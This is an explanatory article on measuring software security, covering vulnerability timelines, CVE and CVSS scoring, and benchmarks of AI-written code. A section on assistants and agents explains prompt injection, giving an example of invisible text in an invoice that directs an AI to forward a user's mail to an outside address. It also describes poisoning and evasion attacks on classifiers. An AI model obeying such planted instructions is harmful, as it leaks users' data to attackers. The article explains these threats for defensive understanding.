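# Measuring the security of deployed systems, and when their flaws come to light

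## What a security flaw is, and the stages of its life

Security measurement is the attempt to state, in numbers where possible, how well a computer system withstands deliberate misuse. The field has no standard unit. A buyer can compare two payroll programs on price, development time and features, but no seller can quote a comparable figure for how secure either one is. Instead, people mostly count the flaws found in a product and measure how serious they were and how long they went unnoticed. To interpret these figures, a reader has to know what qualifies as a flaw and which events in its history have recorded dates.

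Much of the vocabulary comes from two organisations. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program is a voluntary international effort to catalogue publicly known flaws. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes general computer security definitions and a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems.

### Goals, attackers and flaws

A security goal is a property that a system must keep even when someone attacks it. Engineers usually name confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (outsiders cannot alter the data or change the system's behaviour) and availability (the people who rely on the system can use it when they need it). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in the NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* that machine-learning researchers tend to say "privacy" where others in security say "confidentiality". In this usage,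 "privacy" covers the secrets of both the model and the people in its training data.

No system meets its goals against everybody, so a claim about security needs a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Some attackers can only send queries to an AI model, as any customer could, while others can change the data that developers train it on or the documents it will read later. Attackers' knowledge ranges from "black-box", where they know little or nothing of the system's inner workings, to "white-box", where they know everything. Testers assume white-box knowledge to see the worst case. A payroll program may be secure against a stranger on the internet but vulnerable to a clerk with a valid login, so a buyer who hears only about the stranger may think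 the program is more secure than it is.

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness that an attacker can use to break a security goal. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define it as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy, including an implicit one. Implicit policies matter because few vendors write down rules that everyone takes for granted, such as that employees must not read each other's payslips.

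An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)*, a trade-press glossary entry, distinguishes between the flaw, the exploit and the attack. The distinction matters for counting because a flaw can exist for years before anyone writes an exploit for it, and several exploits may use the same flaw.

Most software errors are not vulnerabilities. A bug is any behaviour the makers did not intend, such as a payroll program that rounds overtime to the wrong cent. Under the CVE Program's rules, an error with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, so the rounding bug would become one only if somebody could exploit it, for example to raise their own pay. Accidents differ from attacks because nobody chooses their timing or target, though a company can lose the same records whether a disk fails or an attacker wipes it. Vassilev and colleagues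 accordingly define attacks on availability and integrity as "deliberate interference", and leave failures such as plain inaccuracy outside their taxonomy.

A failure rate from ordinary use is a poor guide to what happens when someone deliberately looks for a fault. Suppose a fault appears on one possible input in a billion, and a company enters 10,000 inputs a day roughly at random. The fault would turn up about once in 274 years, and the company could sensibly ignore it. But an attacker who has worked out which input triggers the fault will send that one first.

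Deciding what counts as a vulnerability takes some judgment. The CVE Program normally excludes stealing a machine or simply flooding a service with traffic, and normally includes an insecure factory setting that customers would not expect. It also allows for flaws that arise without any change to the system, as when an encryption method that was sound when programmers chose it becomes a vulnerability because computers have grown faster.

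### From the first mistake to the last installation

An invented example shows the usual stages. A payroll program lets employees download their payslips, which are numbered. A developer rewrites the download page, and the new page checks that the user has logged in but not that the payslip belongs to that user. Anyone with a login who requests a different number receives a colleague's salary, home address and bank details. Ordinary use never reveals the flaw because the page shows employees links only to their own payslips, and a test that people can download their payslips always passes.

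| Stage | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 4 March 2023 | The developer leaves out the ownership check |
| Release | 2 May 2023 | The vendor ships version 6.0 to customers |
| Discovery | 10 February 2026 | A security researcher notices the missing check |
| Report | 12 February 2026 | The researcher writes to the vendor |
| Fix | 14 April 2026 | The vendor releases version 8.2, which restores the check |
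| Publication | 30 April 2026 | The vendor and the researcher describe the flaw in public |
| Installation | 9 September 2026 | One slow customer installs version 8.2 |

Version 8.2 is a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. A patch protects customers only once they install it, and the slow customer stayed exposed for almost five months after the fix existed. The vulnerability lifetime is the time from the flaw's introduction to its fix, which here is a little over three years.

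A flaw can become public before or after it is fixed. In 242 (77.56%) of the cases traced in *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), the vendor's fix came before public disclosure, by a mean of 16.63 days. The vendor disclosed the flaw before fixing it in only 7 cases (2.24%). The fix followed after a mean of 39.96 days, though seven cases are too few to give a reliable average. The sample includes only flaws that became public, so it leaves out those that a vendor fixed without comment or never heard of.

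The usual order of these stages reflects a convention. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes two older practices: direct disclosure, where the discoverer and the vendor negotiate in private and may tell nobody else, and full disclosure, where the discoverer goes public, possibly without warning the vendor. The prevailing practice today is coordinated disclosure, which gives the vendor a fixed period to prepare a patch before the details are published. Machine-learning researchers, however, tended to publish attacks without first notifying the people who developed or used the algorithm, according to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021).

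A flaw can also stall after discovery. If the vendor's own staff find it, no outsider reports it and no outside deadline starts. Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that the regulations that reach vendors all take effect when a third party observes exploitation, not when a vendor merely knows of a flaw. On this reading, the vendor can choose how long to wait before disclosing. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and a lawyer might dispute parts of it. But if the payroll vendor had noticed the missing check in 2024 and given it low priority, every date in the table could have stayed the same.

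A worse problem with the discovery date is that it records only the discovery somebody reported. It shows that someone knew of the flaw by then, but an attacker may have found it at any point after the mistake entered the code. Suppose an employee at one customer had discovered the flaw by accident in November 2024 and had read colleagues' payslips ever since. The requests would look like ordinary downloads. If the company kept no log of who opened which payslip, nobody would ever learn of it, and the public history would still give February 2026 as the discovery date.

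That employee would have been using a zero-day, a vulnerability that someone exploits before a fix is publicly available. Official definitions differ on what qualifies. NIST's *zero day attack* entry refers to a "previously unknown" vulnerability, while *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat*, from Virginia's information-technology agency (VITA), also includes flaws that have no security fix. An attack on the payroll program on 1 March 2026 clearly meets VITA's definition, because there was no patch, but it is doubtful whether it meets NIST's, because the vendor had known of the flaw for over two weeks. VITA's wider definition makes more sense from the customer's side, since the customer could not have installed anything to prevent the attack.

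A CVE record is the catalogue entry for one disclosed vulnerability. The CVE Program's *Terminology* describes the CVE ID as a unique identifier that lets several parties know they are discussing the same flaw, and the record as the descriptive data attached to that ID. A CVE Numbering Authority, often the vendor, assigns the ID and writes the record. The payroll flaw might be CVE-1900-0001, since the CVE Program reserves the prefix CVE-1900 for examples. The program's rules call for an ID whether or not a fix exists, and require the numbering authority to publish the record within 72 hours of making the ID public. A record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw as far as the authority can determine it, describe the flaw in prose, and cite a public reference.

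The same list of minimum contents doesn't include when the flaw entered the code or whether anyone has exploited it. The CVE Program's *About CVE Records* explains that a record starts with a discovery. Information about anything earlier has to come from other sources.

### Classifiers, assistants and agents

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from patterns in example data, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. In a workplace, the system includes the trained model, the company data it draws on, the tools it can operate and the permissions it holds. It can have flaws like the one in the payroll example, because most of it is ordinary software, and it can also have flaws that come from the model.

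The oldest and simplest kind is the classifier, which sorts inputs into categories. A spam filter sorts mail into wanted and unwanted, and a fraud detector does much the same with payments. Developers train the model on examples that people have labelled, then use it on new ones, and attackers can interfere at either stage. In a poisoning attack, they slip their own examples into the training data. Researchers had used this method against spam filters by 2008, according to Vassilev and colleagues. In an evasion attack, they adjust a message until the trained filter lets it through.

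The CVE Program, which maintains the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, advises against treating evasion of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. This guidance appears to rule out a CVE record for most spam that gets past a filter, even though the attacker has reached their goal.

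An office assistant that answers questions from company files uses a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, a separate search system picks out passages from the company's files that seem relevant, and the software gives the model the question and those passages to write an answer. If the search reaches files that the employee has no right to open, the answer may reveal their contents, which is the same kind of flaw as the payslip flaw. Anyone who can edit a file that the search covers can also influence what the model reads.

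An agent also takes actions. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as software that repeatedly prompts a model, runs the tool the model's output selects, using the details the output supplies, and includes the result in the next prompt. To arrange a meeting, an agent might read the inbox, consult a calendar, send an invitation, then read the reply and act on it. An employee may disbelieve a bad answer from a manipulated assistant, but a manipulated agent may send an email before anyone can check it.

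The CVE Program bars numbering authorities from refusing to assign an ID to a flaw merely because the product uses artificial intelligence. But it advises them not to assign IDs to flaws in products that were never publicly available, so the catalogue will normally omit flaws in an assistant that a firm builds for its own staff.

### One stream of text

Assistants and agents have a distinctive weakness because of how text reaches the model. The surrounding software gives the model one long sequence of text, made up of the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the employee's request, and any files, emails or web pages the task calls for. Developers can label the parts of this sequence and train a model to give some parts more authority than others. But a sentence in a supplier's email is still in the same sequence as the employee's request, and the model may treat it as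 another instruction to follow.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in content that a language model will read, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain a sentence in small or invisible type directing any AI system to forward recent mail to an outside address. An employee who asks for a summary of the morning's messages could trigger the attack without ever opening the invoice. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and its victim is often the user. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and tries to override the developer's instructions.

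This attack can violate all of the ordinary security goals. The forwarded mail breaks confidentiality, and Vassilev and colleagues describe planted text that makes a model summarise a source falsely, gives it a time-consuming task, or forbids it to use its search function. They compare the underlying weakness to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

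Prompt injection has a similar cause but is harder to fix. The payroll vendor could find the missing check, restore it and tell customers which version contained the fix. In a language model, no single line of code is responsible for the failure to separate instructions from data. Defences available in March 2025 included special training, detectors and filters that strip instructions out of incoming documents, but Vassilev and colleagues judged that none gave full protection. They advised designers to assume that injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material, and to limit what the model can do there, for instance by dividing the work among several models with different permissions.

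## Why security is harder to measure than cost, build time or functionality

A company choosing between two payroll programs can get the price from the contract and the build time from the vendor's records, and it can run a month of test payslips to see whether each program calculates tax correctly. But that trial would not reveal that a program fails to check whether a payslip belongs to the employee opening it.

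| Quantity | Unit | When the value is known | Who can observe it | What evidence settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Money | At purchase, with upkeep added each year | Buyer and seller | Contracts and invoices |
| Build time | Days or working hours | At delivery | The vendor, and any customer who waited for it | Dated records of the work |
| Functionality | Share of required tasks the system performs | During testing, and again in daily use | Anyone who uses the system | Trying the tasks |
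| Security | No agreed unit | Insecurity: when somebody shows a working attack. Security: never with certainty | Attackers and testers, each for the attacks they try | One working attack settles that the system is insecure. No observation settles that it is secure |

A company buying payroll software can't test it on every possible payslip, but it can test functionality on a sample. If 3,000 randomly chosen payslips from past years all come out right, the company can be about 95% confident that the program would get fewer than one in 1,000 wrong, provided that future payslips resemble past ones. Security can't be estimated this way because attackers choose their own inputs, so after 3,000 failed attacks the company knows only that those 3,000 failed.

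*Directions in Security Metrics Research* (Jansen, 2009), a report for NIST, distinguishes two things a buyer might want to know about a system's protections. The protections are correct if they do what their specification requires, and effective if they withstand attack and do nothing beyond what their makers intended. The login check on the payslip page was correct, since it kept out everyone without an account, but it was not effective.

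### Why failed attacks prove so little

The basic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To call a system secure is to claim that no attack within the threat model will break its security goals.
2. One successful attack refutes that claim.
3. The possible attacks include some that nobody has thought of, so testers can only ever try a part of them.
4. Therefore no set of failed attacks proves that the system is secure.

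Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that protection always concerns the future, and that a prediction without a deadline can never be proved wrong. He had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Someone who calls that password insecure can always reply that the break-in has not happened yet.

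Adding a deadline makes the claim testable, as in "Nobody will read a colleague's payslip before the end of 2027." But the payroll company would not learn whether that was true until January 2028, long after it had to choose a program, and it might not learn even then. Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, but the company might never have noticed the employee who read colleagues' payslips. A clean record can mean that the system is sound, that nobody attacked it, or that an attack succeeded unnoticed.

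Herley accepts that people can observe whether a system meets a stated security goal, but a list of such goals can be incomplete. The payroll vendor could have set the goal "only logged-in users can download payslips", met it perfectly, and still been open to attacks it didn't cover. Each time an attacker exploits something missing from the list, the vendor adds another goal, which amounts to admitting that the list was a stand-in for the real aim of avoiding harm.

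Another option is to call a system insecure if harm can happen, whether or not it ever does. This is closer to how many security engineers talk, but the stricter definition is no easier to test, because nobody can observe that harm is impossible.

Scientific laws can be refuted but never finally proved. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) takes the same view of security claims, and proposes that they should develop through counterexamples, as the philosopher Karl Popper thought scientific theories did. That seems right as an account of how security knowledge grows, but it is less reassuring for a buyer than for a physicist. A law of physics that fails only in extreme conditions remains useful everywhere else, whereas attackers deliberately seek out the conditions in which a system fails. The system also changes while people are testing it. Jansen observes that patches and updates reset the baseline,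 so the version that survived years of attacks may not be the one the customer now runs.

Failed attacks still provide some evidence of security. If ten skilled testers each spend a month on a program and find nothing, a buyer can conclude that it is probably harder to attack than a program that was broken into in an afternoon. The buyer can't tell how much harder, or for which attackers.

### Precautions that no evidence can retire

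Herley also argues that nobody can refute the claim that a security precaution is necessary. Security experts often make such claims, meaning that any system without the precaution is insecure. To refute one, a critic would have to produce a secure system that lacks the precaution, but nobody can observe that a system is secure.

In Herley's notation, Y is the set of systems that will avoid bad outcomes and X is the set of systems that take a given precaution. "X is necessary for Y" means that every system in Y is also in X. Refuting this claim would require finding a system that is in Y but not in X, and observation can never show that a system is in Y. "X is sufficient for Y" means that every system in X is also in Y, which one successful attack on a system that takes the precaution would refute.

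A newly discovered attack can show that a precaution is needed, but no evidence, not even years without an attack, can show that one is unnecessary. Herley's main example is the advice that passwords should be long, varied, unique to each account, never written down and regularly changed. He found no organisation that supported these rules with evidence of better outcomes. He concludes that nobody gets feedback on whether the rules work, not that they are useless.

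The rules can also add up to more than anyone can follow. Herley cites a calculation for a person with 100 accounts, each with its own random 40-bit password, where a bit is the information in one coin toss. The passwords come to 4,000 bits, and remembering which one belongs to which account takes about 525 more. The total is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. A unique password is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from spreading to another, but treating it as necessary for all 100 accounts requires people to remember more than they can.

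Many practitioners make the milder claim that a precaution *improves* security, but this is also hard to test. Even if people who follow the advice fare no better than people who don't, the advice may still be sound. The precaution may matter only in an attack that hasn't happened yet, just as lifeboats matter only when a ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now. And if an attack hits one user in a million each year, a study would probably have to follow millions of people for several years to detect a difference.

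Herley proposes stating in advance under what conditions a precaution should make a visible difference. For example, the claim that two-step login improves security is too vague to be disproved. A testable version would be that, among companies that receive fraudulent login emails, those with two-step login will have fewer hijacked accounts within a year. A company could then compare the size of that effect with the effect of another precaution. This approach does not measure security as a whole, but it yields figures that a company could use to decide what to spend money on.

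### Why one number would not serve every buyer

Even a company that accepted some uncertainty would struggle to work out a system's strength from the strength of its parts. Engineers can rate a safe by how long it resists a skilled person with particular tools. Suppose a payroll database sits behind a network filter, a login page and encryption, each of which takes an attacker ten days to get through. If the attacker can work on the layers one at a time, all three take thirty days, and a fourth adds only ten more. If their difficulties multiplied, three layers would take 1,000 days.

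The strengths of software layers rarely multiply in this way, and the ten-day figure is itself unreliable because a single programming mistake can reduce it to minutes. An attacker who buys a copy of the product can also study every layer at home, where failed attempts raise no alarm. Extra layers may still be worth having because they give the defender more chances to notice an intruder, but their combined strength can't be reliably calculated from the strength of each one.

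Parts that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. *Cybersecurity Metrics* (Xu, Trivedi and Nadkarni, 2019), a workshop report on why measurement is hard, lists this first among 17 barriers. In the payroll example, it was reasonable to number the payslips and to let staff download them from a page. The leak came from combining the two without checking that a payslip belonged to the person downloading it.

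Even a total security score would mean different things to different buyers. Jansen notes that of two organisations running the same platform with equally sensitive data, one may reasonably judge it adequate while the other does not. They face different attackers and can tolerate different losses. A small shop might accept that a determined intruder could read its payroll, but an intelligence agency could not, because its payroll would reveal who works for it.

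Most security ratings rest on expert judgement, which assessors may record as 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high. Jansen warns that when experts attack a system to test it, the results sometimes cannot be repeated, because they depend on the tester's talent. He also expects an initial assessment to look too favourable later, as people learn about weaknesses that nobody had imagined. Automatic counts are ambiguous. If antivirus software detects more viruses this month, there may be more attacks, the software may have improved, or some other defence may have stopped working.

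Researchers have proposed many more sophisticated measures. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed a large part of the work published between 1981 and 2008 and found that the validity of most methods was still "strikingly unclear". The methods borrowed from computer science, economics and reliability theory, but it was uncertain what valid results they had produced about systems in operation. Ten years later, Xu and colleagues still listed the difficulty of validating models and the lack of good public data among the barriers they identified. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot) found little agreement even on what it would mean for security research to be scientific.

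Security may be hard to measure partly because the word is so broad. *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2010), a response to Verendel, compares it to "health". No single number represents a person's health correctly, yet doctors measure blood pressure and find it useful. This is a fair criticism of the search for one figure, but it doesn't show which security measurements people have checked against later outcomes, as they have with blood pressure.

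The lack of a visible measure also affects what vendors build. In a hypothetical market, buyers would pay $100 per employee for a secure payroll program and $60 for an insecure one, half of the programs on sale are secure, and nobody can tell them apart. A careful buyer offers the average, $80. If a secure program costs $90 to produce and an insecure one $50, vendors of secure programs lose money at that price and leave the market. Buyers eventually notice that only insecure programs remain, and offer $60. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car.

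Unlike the owner of a bad used car, who usually knows that it is bad, a software vendor may not know which flaws its program contains. But the vendor does know how much time it spent looking for them, which the buyer can't easily check. The incentive is much the same as in the used-car market, because the vendor pays for extra checking immediately and customers can't see what they are getting for it.

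### What proofs, key lengths and attacker effort can measure

The most direct challenge to the argument is formal verification, in which programmers prove mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. A proof can cover every possible input, including those no tester would think of. So it can be possible to know something about all attacks even though testers can try only some of them.

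One well-known case is CompCert, a compiler that its makers had formally verified. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a machine can run. John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, built a tool called Csmith that tests compilers with randomly generated programs, and in 2011 he reported 325 bugs across various C compilers. *The HACMS program*, an article about using formal methods to remove exploitable bugs, reports that CompCert was among the compilers with bugs. Its bugs were in a part that nobody had yet verified and in the description of the hardware. In CompCert's middle section, Csmith found none of the errors it had found in every other compiler, even after about six years of processor time.

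This is impressive evidence for formal proof, but it also shows the limits of proof, because both kinds of bug lay in things the proof had assumed. A proof that the payslip page gives each document only to its owner would have prevented the flaw in the payroll example, if somebody had thought to write down that requirement. It would not cover a clerk who leaves a printed payslip on a desk.

Herley distinguishes two sorts of assumption in security proofs. Some concern what an attacker cannot do, such as solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time, and a successful attack would expose a mistake in them. Others concern what an attacker can do, such as obtain the file of stored passwords. If an assumption of this second sort is too pessimistic, no observation will reveal the error, and the defender will keep protecting against something that would not have happened. A proof can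 therefore show that a measure is sufficient under stated assumptions, but not that it is necessary in practice.

Cryptography, the design of codes and ciphers, comes closest to having a real unit of security. Cryptographers say a cipher has 128-bit security if the best known attack takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. An attacker trying a trillion keys a second would need roughly 10<sup>19</sup> years to try 2<sup>128</sup> keys, and each additional bit doubles the work. A buyer can compare two ciphers by their bits of security.

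A security estimate based on the best *known* attack can fall when someone thinks of a better one. A security proof helps only against the attacks it covers and under the assumptions it makes. When NIST ran a competition to choose a new standard cipher, one candidate, DFC, came with "provable" security. The *Status Report on the First Round* explains that the proofs covered some forms of attack under a particular mathematical model. Other researchers then applied attacks from outside the model to reduced versions of the cipher. DFC's designers accepted that a cipher of this kind also had to be secure on other grounds, but maintained that the proofs added something.

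A cipher is also a small part of a working system. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes review fifteen years of their own criticisms of security proofs. Some of the inadequate definitions they discuss concern side channels, where an attacker learns a secret from something incidental, such as how long a computation takes. The payroll vendor could have encrypted every payslip with an excellent cipher, and the faulty page would still have decrypted them for anyone who asked.

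In the 1990s a group from City University and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tried to apply the cryptographers' idea to whole systems by measuring how much effort an attacker needs. The *Conference Report* on COMPASS '94, a meeting on computer assurance, mentions an experiment in which Brocklehurst, Littlewood, Olovsson and Jonsson had college students break into a computer system. Two years later Jonsson and Olovsson presented a statistical model of such break-ins. According to the *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, the breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution with an expected value of four hours.

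If the time needed to break into a system follows an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours, the chance that the system survives *t* hours of attack is e<sup>−*t*/4</sup>. That is 78% for the first hour and 14% for eight hours. The model also implies that attackers who have failed all day are no closer to success than when they began. If a second system had a mean of forty hours against similar students, it could reasonably be called harder to break into. This makes security much more measurable, because it replaces a yes-or-no property with a quantity that has a unit and a range.

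However, the four hours depend on those students as well as that system, so the figure is not a fixed property of the computer. A professional might need ten minutes. The first person to succeed may also write a program that repeats the break-in, after which everyone else can break in with almost no effort.

AI researchers have revived the idea with money as the unit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated what it would cost an attacker to get four leading AI models to assist reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no method that worked across the board for less than an estimated $14,000. Such figures are only upper limits on the cost of the cheapest attack, because somebody with a better idea may succeed for less than the testers did.

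### Code that works and code that is safe

Tests of AI-written code provide some of the clearest evidence that a program can work and still be insecure, because researchers can score functionality and security on the same tasks. In *BaxBench*, Vero and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server, for 392 tasks across 28 scenarios. They ran each program to see whether it worked, then attacked it with exploits that experts had prepared. A program that survives these exploits might still fall to others, so such a score sets only an upper limit on how many of the programs are secure.

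The BaxBench programs are written from scratch, while most professional programmers work on large existing projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on that kind of work in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* "Vibe coding" means describing a feature in ordinary language and accepting the resulting code with little review. Their benchmark, SusVibes, contains 186 tasks in projects that average about 236,000 lines of code.

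Zhao and colleagues built each task from a flaw that human programmers had introduced into an open-source project and later fixed. They took the version before the fix and had an AI agent delete the whole feature that contained the flaw. Another agent wrote a request for that feature, working from the flawed version so that the request would not hint at the fix. The agent under test then had to write the missing feature. It passed on functionality if its code passed the project's existing tests, and on security if the code also passed tests that the programmers had added with their fix.

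This design depends on tests that distinguish security from functionality. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the old flawed code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the fixed code passed both. They checked every security test by hand and rewrote those that required one particular solution when another would have been just as safe.

SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model edit and run code, produced the most working code of the agents tested when it used Claude 4 Sonnet. Its solutions worked on 57.0% of the tasks but were both working and secure on only 11.8%, so about four in five of the working solutions were insecure. In one task, involving the website-building toolkit Django, the agent wrote a password check that always gave the right answer. But when an account had no usable password, the check returned immediately instead of taking as long as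 a full check, so someone measuring the delay could work out which usernames existed. An ordinary functional test would miss this flaw because it checks the answer and not the time taken.

Models that solved more tasks did not reliably write more secure code. On the tasks that all four tested models solved, 18.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although Gemini solved far fewer tasks overall. Every agent received a general reminder about security, and adding a more specific warning helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues also told SWE-agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid, the share of tasks with secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share with working solutions fell from 57.0% to 55.4%.

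Those models are now old. Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools, has run newer ones on an extended version of SusVibes and publishes the scores in its *Agent Security League* (2026). The highest scores found are from early September 2026 and appear in Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026). The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

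| Agent and model | Scored by | Works | Works and passes security tests | Share of working code that fails them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | Endor Labs, March 2026 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | Compagna, September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | Compagna, September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

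The newest models do clearly better on the security tests, but more than half of their working solutions still fail them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 have nearly the same functional score, yet one passes the security tests about three times as often as the other. A buyer who saw only the functional scores would have no reason to expect this difference.

The scores from the two groups aren't strictly comparable. Endor Labs leaves out tasks whose security tests it considers too strict, and it gives no credit when an agent has copied or remembered the published fix. It scored SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet at 7.8% on security, while Zhao and colleagues scored it at 11.8%. Endor Labs has also changed its methods. Compagna's *Recall not reasoning* reported in June 2026 that some of the security scores had at first been too high, partly because of scoring errors and partly because agents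 had recalled fixes from their training data.

Which model ranks first on security depends on whether remembered fixes count. Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 46.4% to 41.3% when they are included, but trails it by 32.4% to 37.4% when they are not. Excluding them, as Endor Labs does, makes sense for predicting how an agent will handle new code, where there is no published fix to remember. There is no comparable argument over the cost of the runs or how long they took.

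Even a perfect security score on SusVibes would show only that the code avoided the flaws it was tested for. A task has on average 67 functional tests and between three and four security tests, which look for a flaw that somebody had already found in the human version. Code that passes may contain other flaws. Nobody could have written those security tests when the original feature came out, because its developers didn't know about the flaw.

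Endor Labs measured the cost, build time, functionality and security of code written by Claude Fable 5.1. The model's 200 attempts cost $672 and took an average of nine and a half minutes each, and automated tests showed which of them worked. In ordinary use there would be no ready-made security tests, so somebody would have to read the code. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) puts the cost of that reading at roughly $7,800, more than eleven times the cost of producing the code. The reviewer has to read all of it because nobody can tell which solutions are secure without checking them.

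## What vulnerability counts, severity scores and exploitation lists record

Few companies can inspect the code they run, so they use published figures about known flaws to decide what to repair and sometimes what to buy. The table gives five of these figures for the payslip flaw in the invented payroll program, 150 days after the flaw was published on 30 April 2026. The 1% forecast is an assumption, and the other values follow from the example.

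| Measure | What it records | Value for the payslip flaw | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE count | Flaws that somebody found, reported and published | 1 | How insecure a product is |
| CVSS base score | How easy a flaw is to exploit and how much harm it can do | 6.5 out of 10 (medium) | The risk to a particular company |
| EPSS | The forecast chance that somebody, somewhere, will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days | 1% | The chance that a particular company will be attacked |
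| LEV | The estimated chance that attackers have already exploited the flaw | 4.9% | Evidence of an attack |
| Known-exploited catalogue | Flaws for which the catalogue's keepers accept evidence of real attacks | Not listed | A complete list of the flaws attackers use |

If an employee had been reading colleagues' payslips since November 2024 without anyone noticing, every value in the table would be the same.

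### One flaw, one record

The payslip flaw and a flaw that crashes an obscure image viewer each add one to the year's total of CVE records. A product's count depends on how many flaws it contains, how hard people search for them, and whether the vendor publishes what they find. A payroll vendor with no security staff may have no CVE records, so a buyer who favored vendors with the fewest records would rank it first.

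Counts also depend on the people who process reports. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that published records often dip because staff are on holiday or ill. It also notes that AI assistants now produce throwaway applications whose flaws never reach a CVE registry.

### How to score severity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. It is owned by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of security incident responders. In version 3.1, which is still widely used, an assessor answers eight multiple-choice questions about the flaw, and a formula converts the answers into a base score.

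Four of the answers describe how hard the attack is. An attacker can reach the payslip page over the internet (0.85), the attack needs no special conditions (0.77), the attacker needs an ordinary login (0.62), and no victim has to click on anything (0.85). The formula multiplies these values together with a constant:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

Three more answers describe the harm. The flaw exposes everyone's pay and bank details, so the loss of confidentiality is high (0.56), but the attacker can't alter anything or stop the service, so integrity and availability each get 0:

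Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0)(1 − 0)] ≈ 3.60

The last factor in the score is whether the attack reaches beyond the vulnerable component into another system. Here it does not, so the score is the sum, 6.43, which the rules round up to 6.5. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or more as critical.

The decimals make the result look more exact than it is. If the assessor called the loss of confidentiality "low" because each request reveals only one payslip, the score would fall to 4.3. Version 4.0, which FIRST released in 2023, replaces this formula with a lookup table that ranks combinations of answers, and the payslip flaw scores 7.1 under it. A company that promised to fix every high-severity flaw within a month would have to fix this one by that deadline under version 4.0 but not under version 3.1. A score of 8 also doesn't mean twice as much harm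 as a score of 4, because the scale isn't based on a unit of harm.

Assessors can disagree widely about how severe the same flaws are. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability-data firm VulnCheck, compared severity ratings from Anthropic's AI model Claude with those from the affected software's maintainers in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers know better how people use their software, but they also have a reason to play down its faults, so the gap doesn't show exactly how far Claude was off.

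A published CVSS score is hard to check without the answers used to calculate it. Anthropic (2026) lists a flaw in Ghost, a publishing platform, that let an attacker without a login read anything in the database, and gives it a score of 9.1. Under CVSS version 3.1, a flaw that only exposes data to such an attacker would normally score 7.5. A score of 9.1 would fit if the attacker could also alter the data, perhaps by stealing an administrator's credentials. The absence of the scoring answers is one of the main complaints in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026).

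Many flaws have no independent severity score. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and other details to CVE records. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, NIST has moved about 29,000 backlogged records to a category called "Not Scheduled". A company that prioritizes repairs by score can easily mistake a missing score for a low one.

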